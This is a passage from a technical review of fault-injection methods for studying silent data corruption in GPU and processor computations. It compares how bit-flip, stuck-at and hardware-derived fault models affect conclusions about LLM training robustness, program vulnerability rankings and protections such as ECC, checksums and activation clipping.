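|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 74 |
| 1 | 4.30 | 74 |
| About 10, spread over the run | 4.33 | 76 |
| 9 in a row | 4.35 | 77 |
| About 100, spread over the run | 4.77 | 118 |
| All 1,000 | 7.38 | 1,600 |

A researcher who injected this flip once would conclude that training is resilient to it, but one who injected it at every step would conclude that it ruins the model. Almost everything else stayed the same, so this is the clearest evidence that the fault's duration can reverse the conclusion.

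The middle rows also suggest that clustering matters little for short faults. Nine faulty steps in a row did about as much harm as ten scattered ones. The difference in loss, 0.02, is close to the variation between runs, and the cluster began halfway through training, which left less time to recover. A cluster of several hundred steps could behave differently.

The chosen flip is severe, multiplying or dividing a BF16 value by 2⁶⁴, and Altenbernd and colleagues describe their fault rates as stress tests. In a longer experiment, they trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters for 10,000 steps. Faults started about once every 100 steps, lasted one to five steps and affected the most sensitive multiplications. The final loss rose by 0.08 to 0.12, and each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Because the researchers selected damaging bits and locations,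 the results give little indication of what share of real faults would do harm.

### From ten wrong values to a hundred thousand

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) vary how many values go wrong at once. For each injection, they choose random elements in the output of one part of the model, or in the corresponding gradients, and flip four random bits in each element. They call these faults transient because no wrong value carries over directly into the next calculation, but they inject faults repeatedly during training.

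The main comparison used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both started from random weights and received 813 fault injections at each setting, over a stretch of about 814 training steps. When each injection corrupted ten elements, the final loss rose by 0.017 for Llama and 0.023 for Qwen, which is an increase of about 2 percent in perplexity, but when each corrupted 100,000 elements, training diverged for both models.

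Even the sparse version is severe for each value it affects. Four random flips in a 16-bit number include the top exponent bit a quarter of the time, so in a group of ten such numbers, at least one has this bit flipped about 94 percent of the time. But according to the gate-level statistics, real defects disturb exponent bits less often than low-order bits.

Xia and colleagues also found that the size of the first disturbance poorly predicted the final harm. They compared faults in different parts of two smaller models, with 135 and 124 million parameters. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused larger jumps in the loss that faded.

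In one variant, only 0.1 percent of the steps were faulty, or about one step in a run of roughly 800. With faults in the queries and keys, the final loss was still outside the range of the fault-free runs, though that range was only about 0.0005 wide. A single faulty step that corrupts 100,000 values can therefore have a lasting effect on the loss, but probably a very small one.

The fault model also affected how well protective methods appeared to work. Altenbernd and colleagues' method detects suspicious weight updates and repeats the step. It restored the final loss to its fault-free value under their own fault model, but removed only about 40 percent of the rise in perplexity when Xia and colleagues tested it on their sparse faults. A detector trained by Yu and colleagues removed less than 5 percent, although Xia and colleagues used it through an adapter without retraining it.

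Both recovery methods also benefit from the assumption that the fault does not return when the software repeats the step. Altenbernd and colleagues switched their faults off during the repetition, as did Xia and colleagues. On a permanently defective GPU, the repetition might go wrong too, perhaps in exactly the same way. Altenbernd and colleagues expect that scheduling changes would usually make the two attempts differ, but they did not test this.

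### Training on machines that are actually defective

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hardware Failures in Deep Learning Training Systems*, He, Hutton and colleagues (2023) took an intermediate approach by simulating hardware faults in training accelerators. Altenbernd and colleagues report that intermittent faults in this study could silently corrupt training and slow its convergence. The models were small compared with current language models. He, Hutton and colleagues also proposed a detector that returns training to an earlier state if the optimizer's running averages exceed calculated bounds.

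Zheng and colleagues later tested that detector at ByteDance. It caught 50 percent of the GPUs with real defects and 33 percent of the faults they injected by changing tensor values. Watching the loss and the size of the gradients caught 25 percent of the real defects and 16 to 17 percent of the injected faults. The injected faults were harder to detect with either method, but many of the real defects had been found because they disturbed a training job, so defects with mild effects are probably missing from the comparison.

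In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied real hardware faults instead of simulated ones. They obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption, and paired each with a healthy server. A compiler fixed the order of all operations so that healthy servers gave bit-for-bit identical results, which meant any difference within a pair was due to corruption.

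To measure the errors separately from their consequences, the researchers compared the two servers' results after each attention or feed-forward block, the two main parts of a layer. They then replaced the faulty server's result with the correct one before the calculation continued. The model had 16 layers and followed the design of Llama 3. Three of the 15 servers made no errors in this test. On the others, the average share of wrong values, where it was not zero, ranged from 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 2.9 percent, depending on the server and the type of calculation.

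Judging by the size of the model, the lowest of these figures corresponds to only one or two wrong values in 4,500 training steps, so that defective server's errors looked almost like those of a healthy server struck by a single particle. At the other extreme, nearly 3 percent of the values in an attention output were wrong, far more than any single flip could corrupt there directly.

Errors also came in bursts. On some servers, long error-free periods separated the bursts, and two servers produced the most errors during the first few steps, perhaps because starting a run puts more load on the system. Measuring the errors also changed the error rate. When Ma and colleagues compared results once per step, one server produced errors at almost every step, but when they compared results after every block, it produced a single burst. They suspect that the extra comparisons reduced the load on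 the accelerators. Zheng and colleagues also found that heavy monitoring lowered the error rates of two defective GPUs.

### Drifting weights and a normal loss

Ma and colleagues then measured the damage to the gradients in an 8-billion-parameter model. They copied the healthy server's weights to the faulty one after each step so errors could not accumulate. Even in the worst case, the difference between the faulty and correct gradients was only 5.1 percent of the size of the correct ones. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, some exponent flips raised the overall gradient size from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹, or to infinity. A repeated exponent flip can therefore distort gradients much more than a real defect, even if the defect corrupts many more values.

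When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate over 2,500 steps, the loss on every faulty server stayed nearly identical to that on its healthy partner. The weights still drifted apart, at similar rates on most servers despite enormous differences in error rate. One server made no errors until step 450, and then its weights also began to drift quickly. They conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate.

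Drift alone is therefore weak evidence of harm. Two healthy runs also end with different weights if they see the training data in a different order. Ma and colleagues made this comparison while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on question-answering tasks. On three tasks for which they give detailed results, the 15 faulty servers produced 45 fine-tuned models:

- In 13 cases, the answers were identical to those of the model trained on a healthy server.
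- In 31 cases some answers differed, but no more than they did after a healthy run with the data in another order.
- In one case a late jump in the loss destroyed the model, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The server that produced the failed model gave normal accuracy on the other two tasks. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar case at ByteDance, in which ten runs started from the same saved state on the same cluster. At least six showed jumps in the loss, at different steps, while others ran normally. One test run on a defective machine is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the defect is.

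The consequences also depend on the training settings. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, trained the same model on 12 faulty servers and counted a result as clearly worse if the final loss was more than 0.5 percent above the healthy one. No server gave a clearly worse result at a learning rate of 0.0005, but five did at 0.005, and one run diverged. Raising β₂, which governs Adam's average of squared gradients, from 0.95 to 0.999 made six results clearly worse. The servers were the same in each comparison, so studies with different settings can get different results even if their fault models match.

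Larger models can also trigger errors that smaller ones do not. One server made no errors when the model's hidden size (the length of the vector that represents each token) was 1,024, but did when it was 2,048. Another produced NaN only with a hidden size of 6,144. Skipping the affected steps did not stop training from diverging after about 1,500 steps, because the remaining gradients were still far too large.

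### Why checksums missed most of the errors

If most hardware errors occurred in matrix multiplication, a checksum should reveal them. For a product C = A × B, the software can add up each row of C and compare the sums with A × (B × w), where w is a column of ones. Multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and both calculations give sums of 41 and 93. If a fault turned the 22 into 23, the first row would add up to 42, which wouldn't match the 41 from the second calculation.

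Computers round floating-point results, so the check must tolerate small differences. If the tolerance in the example were 2, the check would miss the fault. Ma and colleagues ran the check in FP32 and found frequent errors on only one of the 15 servers. They suggest that the errors may have been smaller than the tolerance, that the check's extra work may have reduced the load that triggers errors, or that the errors may have occurred outside the multiplications.

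The number format is another likely reason, because the model otherwise ran in BF16. Zheng and colleagues examined four GPUs whose errors had first appeared in matrix multiplications. All four multiplied correctly in BF16 and FP16, but each failed in FP32 or FP64. On such GPUs, the result of a check in one format may not hold for calculations in another.

This also bears on where researchers inject faults. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits only in 16-bit matrix multiplications, which ran correctly on all four of those GPUs. Ordinary matrix multiplication was the first operation to show an error on only four of the 23 defective GPUs. The others first failed in operations such as attention, normalisation or moving data between parts of the model, although some of those operations also multiply matrices internally.

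Some faults corrupted data other than activations and gradients. In models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, corrupted routing information caused a tensor shape mismatch that stopped the program. In another case, a wrong remainder in a token's number led to an invalid memory access. Engineers initially suspected software bugs. A study that injects faults only into floating-point tensors would miss both failures.

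### Hardware-derived errors in 7,664 training runs

*LLM-PRISM* combines control over the fault with its 6,000 error patterns from the simulated H100. The researchers obtained the patterns by replaying calculations from training and injecting stuck-at faults, with more in larger units. For the training experiments, they kept only errors that escaped the chip's own checks and changed a tensor.

They then trained two GPT-2 models, with 124 and 355 million parameters, on 16 real H100s, injecting errors on one GPU to simulate a defect. Each run had a fixed probability of an error at each step, which ranged from 0.001 to 1 across runs. When an error occurred, the injector chose a layer, a tile and a bit pattern, and whether to corrupt an activation, an input gradient or a weight gradient. Input gradients propagate back to the previous layer, while weight gradients go to the optimizer.

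*LLM-PRISM* distinguishes four ways in which the runs went wrong:

- *Spike and recover:* the loss jumps or becomes NaN, the software skips the affected updates, and training returns to normal.
- *Spike and degrade:* these events occur so often that training can no longer recover.
- *Silent degradation:* the loss settles at too high a value without producing NaNs.
- *Gradual drift:* the loss looks normal while the weights move away from those of the fault-free run.

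According to the paper, a transient fault model would reveal only the first. Much of the other evidence supports this, since a single flip in the study by Altenbernd and colleagues left no measurable damage after 1,000 steps. The claim is slightly too strong, though, because in *TrainSDC* about one faulty step was enough to cause a small lasting deviation.

Between 57 and 76 percent of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1 percent of the fault-free value of 28.54. This share depends on the mixture of probabilities and starting points that the researchers chose, so it does not estimate the risk from a typical defective GPU. The relation between error frequency and harm is more useful. The final perplexity was statistically indistinguishable from normal at error probabilities up to 0.01 per step, but it was worse at 0.05 and above. Faults that began earlier in training did more harm.

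Even at a probability of 1, the FP16 runs that produced a valid perplexity had a median final perplexity of 28.58, almost exactly the normal value. But the worst 5 percent had perplexities of about 192 or more. This risk would not be visible in an average, and it matters to anyone who has only one training run.

The drift results need the same caution as those of Ma and colleagues. Some of the larger GPT-2 models with normal or nearly normal perplexity scored worse on two language tests. The faults could have caused this, but fault-free runs with different random seeds can also differ in their answers. *LLM-PRISM* measured a natural variation of up to 1 percent for perplexity but gives no such range for the two tests.

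### Which number format is most resilient?

*LLM-PRISM* ranks FP8 as the most resilient format, followed by BF16 and then FP16. Its results for the smaller model point the other way if a crash counts as harm. The first column of figures is calculated from the other two:

| Format | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
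| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The ranking is based on how widely the final perplexities vary, so it leaves out crashed runs, which have no final perplexity. FP8 looks good by this measure because almost every badly affected run crashes, even though it had the fewest runs that finished normally. An engineer who can restart quickly from a saved state might still prefer a visible crash to a slightly damaged model.

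The paper's explanation is also doubtful for BF16. The format's wide exponent worsens the worst effect of a flipped bit, rather than limiting it as the paper claims, because flipping the top exponent bit can produce far larger numbers in BF16 than in FP16. These numbers may explain why BF16 crashed more often than FP16.

### Does the bit pattern matter?

The paper argues that arbitrary bit flips would give misleading results, but it reports no runs with random flips at the same rates to compare with its 6,000 hardware-derived patterns. Its experiments show that frequent errors do more harm than rare ones, but not whether realistic bit patterns do more or less harm than random ones.

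The injector also makes the patterns somewhat less realistic when it applies them in the training software. It favours single-bit flips, which were a minority in the gate-level study, and it draws a new bit pattern whenever the defect causes an error. A real stuck bit stays in one circuit, so its errors would probably be similar from step to step. If errors in the same direction accumulate while varied ones partly cancel, redrawing the pattern could make the defect seem less harmful than it is.

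Ordinary bit flips can produce much the same kinds of failure. In experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, repeated flips caused NaNs, temporary jumps in the loss, lasting increases in the loss, and weights that drifted while the loss stayed normal. These four failure modes are therefore not evidence for a particular bit pattern.

Comparing the studies suggests that the fault's pattern or location matters. With an error at every step in both studies, the median FP16 run in *LLM-PRISM* ended normally, while the flip that Altenbernd and colleagues chose raised perplexity to about 1,600. But they had picked a damaging bit in a sensitive multiplication and used one GPU, whereas *LLM-PRISM* varied the location and averaged gradients across 16 GPUs. The difference could come from any of these choices.

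The studies also disagree about which part of training is fragile. Altenbernd and colleagues found lasting harm almost only from faults in the backward pass. In *LLM-PRISM*, faults in forward activations and input gradients crashed about 60 percent of runs at matched rates, while faults in weight gradients did little. Averaging over 16 GPUs explains part of the disagreement, because it shrinks an error in one GPU's weight gradients by a factor of 16, but it does not explain why forward faults were so much worse in *LLM-PRISM*. One study's tool corrupts an instruction's input and the other's corrupts the finished output, but no experiment has compared the two tools in the same model.

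A fair test of the bit pattern would repeat the *LLM-PRISM* runs with the same steps, layers, tiles and number of wrong values, changing only which bits are flipped. Further runs could keep one defect's pattern fixed or group its errors into long bursts. Repeating these tests on a model of several billion parameters would also show whether the results hold beyond GPT-2. Of the two GPT-2 models tested, the larger already had a changed perplexity in more of its FP16 runs (13.8 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for the smaller).

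Until someone makes these comparisons, the evidence is strongest that fault duration and the number of corrupted values matter, since changing either one alone turned nearly harmless faults into failed training. An engineer who can inject only simple bit flips should at least repeat them and vary how many values they hit. No one has tested whether hardware-derived bit patterns would then change the verdict further, or what effect long bursts and faults in routing and control data have.

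## When an inaccurate fault model still gives the right answer

How accurate a fault model must be depends on what it is used for. Certifying a car's computer requires a failure rate, and if the vulnerability factors are three times too low, the rate is too. Choosing the more robust of two networks requires only their ranking, which stays correct if the fault model is wrong by the same factor for both. Evaluating a protection method means comparing a network with and without it, and the injected errors must then resemble real ones in whatever property the method relies on.

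Some studies depend even less on a realistic fault model. Bires and colleagues use single flips only as a fully known reference set for checking their sampling method, so the check works whatever real faults look like.

### A failure rate with and without ECC

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer flips bits in stored values, finds that 3 percent of the flips cause a critical error, and applies that figure to the whole chip. For memory it is correct, but faults in the arithmetic units and the control logic do more harm:

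| Part | Faults per billion hours | True chance of a critical error | True failures | Failures at 3% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 900 | 3% | 27 | 27 |
| Arithmetic units | 60 | 5% | 3 | 1.8 |
| Control logic | 10 | 40% | 4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 970 | | 34 | 29.1 |

The estimate is 14 percent too low, which few engineers would worry about. If ECC removes 99.9 percent of the memory faults, however, memory contributes only 0.03 failures, the true total falls to 7.0 and the estimate falls to 2.1. The estimate is then less than a third of the true rate, because ECC has removed nearly all the faults for which the simplification was right.

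The estimate also leads to other wrong conclusions. ECC makes this chip about five times more reliable, but the estimate puts the improvement at nearly fourteenfold. The control logic causes 4 failures and the arithmetic units cause 3, but the estimated figures are 0.3 and 1.8, so an engineer relying on them would protect the arithmetic units next.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found the same pattern in their beam tests of real GPUs, where predictions based on single bit flips were less accurate with ECC than without it.

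### The dispute over ordinary processors

Cho, Mirkhani and colleagues (2013) compared flips in the flip-flops of two processor designs with flips in registers and program variables. Schirmeier and Breddemann (2019) report in *Quantitative Cross-Layer Evaluation of Transient-Fault Injection Techniques for Algorithm Comparison* that the 2013 study found the higher-level methods wrong by a factor of up to 45, with no consistent direction. But Schirmeier and Breddemann also write that "accuracy is not necessarily a requirement" if a method leads to the right design decisions.

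Schirmeier and Breddemann tested that defence on the Arm Cortex-M0, a small processor for microcontrollers. They ran 18 programs, including eight sorting algorithms, and injected 20,000 faults per program with each of five methods. As the reference, they inverted the output of one of the processor's 20,956 gates for one clock cycle. The simpler methods were:

- flipping one of 840 flip-flops
- flipping one of 508 register bits at a random time
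- flipping eight neighbouring register bits at a random time
- flipping a register bit just as the program writes to the register

The share of faults that caused silent data corruption (SDC) differed from the gate-level share by a factor of up to 13.7. Ranking the programs by this share also worked poorly. Single flips in registers at random times put 18 of the 153 pairs of programs in the wrong order. Among the sorting algorithms, 11 of 28 pairs were in the wrong order, compared with about 14 expected from guessing.

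The ranking improved greatly when they changed the measure. A program that runs longer meets more faults, so they compared expected failures per run:

expected failures ∝ SDC share × running time × number of places a fault can strike

With this measure, injecting register flips at random times gave the wrong answer for only 3 of the 153 pairs, and for 1 of the 28 sorting pairs. Schirmeier and Breddemann conclude that register-level injection is good enough for choosing between programs on low-end processors.

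However, much of the agreement comes from running time, which is the same whatever the fault model. Running times range from about 108,000 to 118 million clock cycles, a more than thousandfold difference that can outweigh considerable errors in the SDC share. Heapsort and shellsort, the only pair of sorting programs ranked in the wrong order, have running times within about 3 percent of each other, and their gate-level results were also nearly tied. The experiment is good evidence for including running time in the comparison, but weaker evidence that register flips measure vulnerability well.

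The choice of measure also changed whether a protection appeared to help. One version of bubblesort encodes its data to detect errors, and its SDC share was lower than the plain version's with all five methods. But it takes 42 times as long to run, and by expected failures it was worse than the plain version with four of the five methods, including the gate-level reference. Schirmeier and Breddemann caution that their adaptation of the program to a 32-bit processor may partly explain this result.

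The exception was flipping a bit as the program writes it, which still put 22 of 153 pairs in the wrong order and completely inverted the ranking of the four programs used to test the encoding. GPU studies that use NVBitFI may have the same problem, because it also flips bits in results that an instruction has just written. The method probably fails because it gives every written value the same weight, although a value that stays in a register for a thousand cycles is exposed to faults for a thousand times as long as one that stays for a single cycle.

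A fault model gives the wrong ranking of two programs only if its error differs between them by more than the programs themselves differ. On the Cortex-M0, expected failures at gate level were 7.6 to 21.2 times those at flip-flop level, depending on the program. If the flip-flop results for two of these programs differ by more than a factor of 2.8 (21.2 / 7.6), their order must therefore be right. Neural networks on a systolic array need a wider margin. Tonetto and colleagues found that software error rates were 1.6 times the register-transfer-level (RTL) rates for GoogLeNet and 10.9 times for the vision transformer DeiT-T, so a software comparison of those two could be misleading even if their results differed sixfold.

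### Several flips instead of one

Comparisons between software methods also provide evidence for simple models. In *Quantifying the Accuracy of High-Level Fault Injection Techniques for Hardware Faults*, Wei, Thomas and colleagues (2014) injected errors into six programs through both the compiler's intermediate code and the machine code. According to Schirmeier and Breddemann's summary, the SDC rates agreed closely but the crash rates did not. Both methods corrupt values that software can reach, so their agreement is little evidence about faults that start deeper in the hardware.

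In *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip Errors*, Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson (2020) examined whether several flips do more harm than one. They, too, injected faults into the compiler's intermediate code. They planned 2 to 30 flips per run, either all in the same register or spaced up to 1,000 instructions apart. Testing 15 programs under 180 combinations of settings took 2,700 campaigns and 27 million runs.

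Only about 2 percent of the multi-bit campaigns (roughly 54) had an SDC share more than 5 percentage points above that of the matching single-bit campaign. In most of these, three flips or fewer were enough to produce the highest share.

One probable reason is that extra flips tend to crash a program, and a crashed program produces no silent error. The program sometimes crashed before the injector had made all its planned flips. Flips in a neural network's activations rarely cause a crash, so further errors can add more damage, as they did in the training experiments by Xia and colleagues.

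The 2 percent result also applies only to the number of flips, because every flip went into a register that an instruction was reading or writing. Unless the corrupted value influences a branch, the program still executes the right sequence of instructions, but some of them use wrong data. A fault in a GPU's scheduler can instead leave most of a warp idle, so dozens of results are missing. Thirty random flips in one program's registers would almost never reproduce that. Sangchoolie and colleagues add that their tool, like most, does not weight each error by the number of hardware faults it represents, and they leave open how much weighting would change the results.

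Mirkhani, Cho and colleagues (2014), in *Rethinking Error Injection for Effective Resilience*, traced how a bit flip in a hidden flip-flop affects a processor's registers, using the complex IVM design and the simpler LEON3. Errors that reached the registers changed a single bit in only 15 percent of cases on the IVM and about 45 percent on the LEON3. On the IVM, 35 percent of the errors also reached the registers in more than one clock cycle, so a single corruption at one moment could not represent them.

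The single flip is therefore usually the wrong pattern on these processors, but the results of Sangchoolie and colleagues suggest that adding flips would seldom change the SDC share much. Cho and colleagues found their factor-of-45 error on the same two designs. Most of that error probably comes from where and when faults reach the software, and from how many disappear before they reach it, rather than from the number of wrong bits.

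### GPU rankings close to guesswork

Rankings were much less accurate on GPUs. *GPU Reliability Assessment* (Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) compared software injection with a microarchitectural simulator for eleven programs, mostly from scientific computing and data processing. The software injections used NVBitFI on a real V100. The simulator modelled a closely matched GPU and flipped single bits in its register files, shared memory and caches. The paper calls the simulator's results "cross-layer" because they include everything that happens to a fault between the hardware and the program's output.

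The two methods disagreed about which program was more vulnerable in 23 of the 55 pairs of programs (42 percent). When Yang and colleagues compared the programs' 23 kernels, the separate routines that run on the GPU, the methods disagreed on 109 of 253 pairs (43 percent). Random guessing would get about half of the pairs wrong.

The methods can disagree widely, as they did on the matrix program LUD. About 74 percent of the bit flips injected in software caused silent data corruption (SDC), so an engineer with a limited budget would protect LUD first based on that result. But in the simulator, LUD's SDC rate was extremely low.

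Most of a GPU's storage may be idle while a program runs, and a fault in an unused register has no effect. The simulator counts these faults, while NVBitFI only corrupts values in use. A cache can also discard a corrupted copy before the program reads it and later fetch a correct one from memory. This happens more often in some programs than in others, so no single correction factor can account for it.

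Yang and colleagues found that the amount of hardware a kernel uses explains part of the disagreement. In all 40 pairs where one kernel had both lower software vulnerability and lower hardware use, that kernel was also less vulnerable in the simulator. They doubt that usage figures alone could correct the other rankings. Some of the disagreements may also be due to chance, because the researchers counted every pair, including near ties, and the sampling error for each kind of storage was about 2.35 percentage points.

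A bigger limitation is that the simulated GPU had no ECC. Yang and colleagues left it out to help designers decide what to protect, but a data-centre GPU would correct nearly all of these single flips. They also injected no faults into arithmetic units or schedulers, which cause much of the corruption that remains despite ECC. The study shows that software rankings can be wrong even for storage faults that are themselves single flips, but it does not provide a correct ranking for a GPU with ECC.

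*Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack* (Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, 2021) found similar reversals on Arm processors more complex than the Cortex-M0. The sorting program qsort looked about half as vulnerable as the cryptographic program sha under software injection, but almost twice as vulnerable when the simulation included the full processor. Unlike the Cortex-M0, these processors have caches and execute instructions out of order, which may help explain why software rankings held up better on the Cortex-M0.

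Accuracy has a price. The simulations by Yang and colleagues took 1,258 machine-days, compared with 10 for the software injections.

### Does the protection work?

Yang and colleagues also tested triple modular redundancy, which runs every thread three times and takes a majority vote on the results. It appeared to eliminate SDC under software injection, but in the simulator some SDC remained, and one kernel of the image-processing program SRADv1 had more SDC with the protection than without it.

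Some of the surviving errors came from faults that hit a finished result in a cache. The cache eventually writes the wrong value to memory, and the program cannot catch the error if it never reads that result again. Software injection cannot represent this case because it corrupts only values that an instruction handles.

In most kernels, detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) increased, because the protected programs used three times as much memory and ran for about three times as long. The software injections also produced more crashes from illegal memory accesses, so this side effect could be found without a hardware simulation. The protection made programs more vulnerable overall in only two of the 23 kernels in the simulator results and three in the software results, with one kernel in both groups, although Yang and colleagues write that this happened "frequently".

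Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos report a larger contradiction for a software protection on Arm processors. Higher-level injection showed up to 3.8 times less vulnerability with the protection, but the complete simulation showed up to 30 percent more for some programs.

Cheng, Mirkhani and colleagues (2017), in *Tolerating Soft Errors in Processor Cores Using CLEAR*, evaluated a protection that executes each instruction twice and compares the results. They injected errors at five levels, with flips in flip-flops as the reference:

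| Where the error starts | Share of SDC-causing errors that the protection detected |
|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 86.1% |
| Register, at a random time | 48.8% |
| Register, as the program writes it | 84.8% |
| Program variable, at a random time | 92.1% |
| Program variable, as the program writes it | 100% |

They also express the benefit as a reduction in SDC, which was 3.3-fold for flip-flops and ranged from twofold to more than 100,000-fold for the other levels. These factors exaggerate some of the differences, because the one for flip-flops appears to be adjusted for the protected program taking 2.1 times as long, while the others appear not to be. The detected shares are easier to compare. Flipping a bit as the program writes it gave a detected share within 1.3 percentage points of the reference, although that method was the worst at ranking programs on the Cortex-M0.

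An engineer who corrupted only newly written variables would see no errors escape, as the table shows, and could wrongly decide that further checks were unnecessary. In the flip-flop tests, 49 silent errors escaped, but only 6 did when Cheng and colleagues made the program read back and check each stored value.

They also tested assertions, which check that a program's variables stay within their expected ranges. Assertions reduced SDC by a factor of 1.6 on average with flips in flip-flops and by 4.8 with flips in registers at random times. An engineer who relied on the register results would choose assertions over duplicated instructions, although duplication did better with flips in flip-flops. The average of 4.8 comes mostly from the compression program gzip, for which assertions reduced SDC 19.3-fold with register flips but only twofold with flip-flop flips. The assertion tests covered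 only five programs, so the inaccurate estimate for gzip was enough to change which protection looked better.

### Rankings and protections for neural networks

For neural networks, the most favourable evidence comes from comparing parts of a single network. *HarDNN* (2020) compares feature maps (the channels of a convolutional layer) under a single bit flip in a fixed-point number and under two kinds of error that use random values. The random values caused more errors in total, but each feature map's share of the network's vulnerability stayed nearly the same. For AlexNet, the shares differed by 0.000024 on average. If that figure is per feature map, it is about 3 percent of a typical share, because AlexNet has over a thousand feature maps.

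An engineer looking for the most sensitive feature maps can therefore probably use single flips. But all three kinds of error start in values that software can reach, so the comparison tests only the size and pattern of the error. How often each value suffers a fault also depends on the hardware. Tyagi and colleagues calculated a 60-fold difference between weights in two layers of YOLOv3, which could easily reverse a ranking based on sensitivity alone.

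Rankings of number formats look less stable. In the fault injections that accompanied the neutron-beam tests of YOLOv3, FP16 looked about three times as vulnerable as FP32 under single bit flips, but FP32 looked somewhat more vulnerable when the faults were random values. The two comparisons count different outcomes (any SDC for the flips and critical errors for the random values), so they suggest but don't establish that the ranking depends on the fault model.

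In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening Strategies*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) directly tested three protections that keep activations within limits. Ranger checks for values outside the valid range, Swap ReLU6 replaces the network's activation function with one that never exceeds six, and Adaptive Clipper sets limits and fine-tunes the weights.

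The researchers forced bits in one thread's registers and arithmetic units to stay at 0 or 1 on a real GPU, and measured how often each stuck bit changed a value. They then flipped bits in weights or activations at similar rates. Each table entry names the protection option with the highest accuracy, then gives in brackets the accuracy with that option and with no protection. The register column uses a lower error rate than the others because the GPU crashed when stuck bits changed register values more often.

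| Network | Flips in weights | Flips in activations | Stuck bits in arithmetic units | Stuck bits in registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Swap ReLU6 (81.6%, 66.6%) | Ranger (68.1%, 67.4%) | Ranger (68.5%, 34.3%) | Ranger (78.0%, 73.0%) |
| ResNet18 | Ranger (43.9%, 30.7%) | Ranger (80.4%, 74.0%) | Swap ReLU6 (71.7%, 67.3%) | No protection (87.1%) |
| LeNet5 | Adaptive Clipper (95.0%, 75.5%) | Adaptive Clipper (94.0%, 75.1%) | Adaptive Clipper (91.6%, 86.2%) | Ranger or no protection (98.0%) |

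For two of the three networks, the protection that works best against flips in activations also works best against stuck bits in arithmetic units. For flips in weights, this is true of one network. Esposito and colleagues' conclusion that the more detailed injection completely changes the ranking is therefore too strong for the top-ranked protection. The mismatch is worrying for ResNet18, where Ranger gave the best accuracy with both kinds of flip but only 42.5 percent with stuck arithmetic units, nearly 25 points less than no protection.

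The size of the benefit changed with the fault model even where the best protection method stayed the same. For MobileNetV2, Ranger gained less than one percentage point with bit flips in activations, but 34 points with stuck arithmetic units. A team that tested Ranger only with flips in activations might decide that it was not worth adding.

The accuracies need some caution because the paper's text names different winners for MobileNetV2 in different places, and two of that network's fault-free accuracies are identical to ResNet18's, probably through a copying error. The stuck bits are also a simplified model, confined to one thread and without faults in the scheduler.

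Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022) designed the protection in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* around hardware-derived errors. They capped the activations of the image classifier ResNet44 at six, moved the cap to directly after each convolution, and corrupted blocks of the network's feature maps during training. They considered single bit flips unsuitable for training because, in their experience, these barely affected the network.

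They then tested the protected network with two fault models in NVBitFI. With single flips, the network made almost no wrong predictions. With random values across a whole warp, wrong predictions fell more than tenfold on a task with ten classes and 3.2-fold on one with a hundred. Both fault models supported using the protection, but single flips alone would have suggested that it prevented almost all wrong predictions.

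The two fault models may agree because very large values cause much of the harm under both, and a cap removes those values however they arose. This explanation doesn't apply to protections that depend on a peculiarity of the injected error. For example, single flips can make modulo-3 residue checkers and NaN checks look more effective than they are. Single-flip tests can still expose a bad detector if the detector misses some of the flips, but to show that a detector is good enough, engineers need to test it with the errors that the hardware actually produces.
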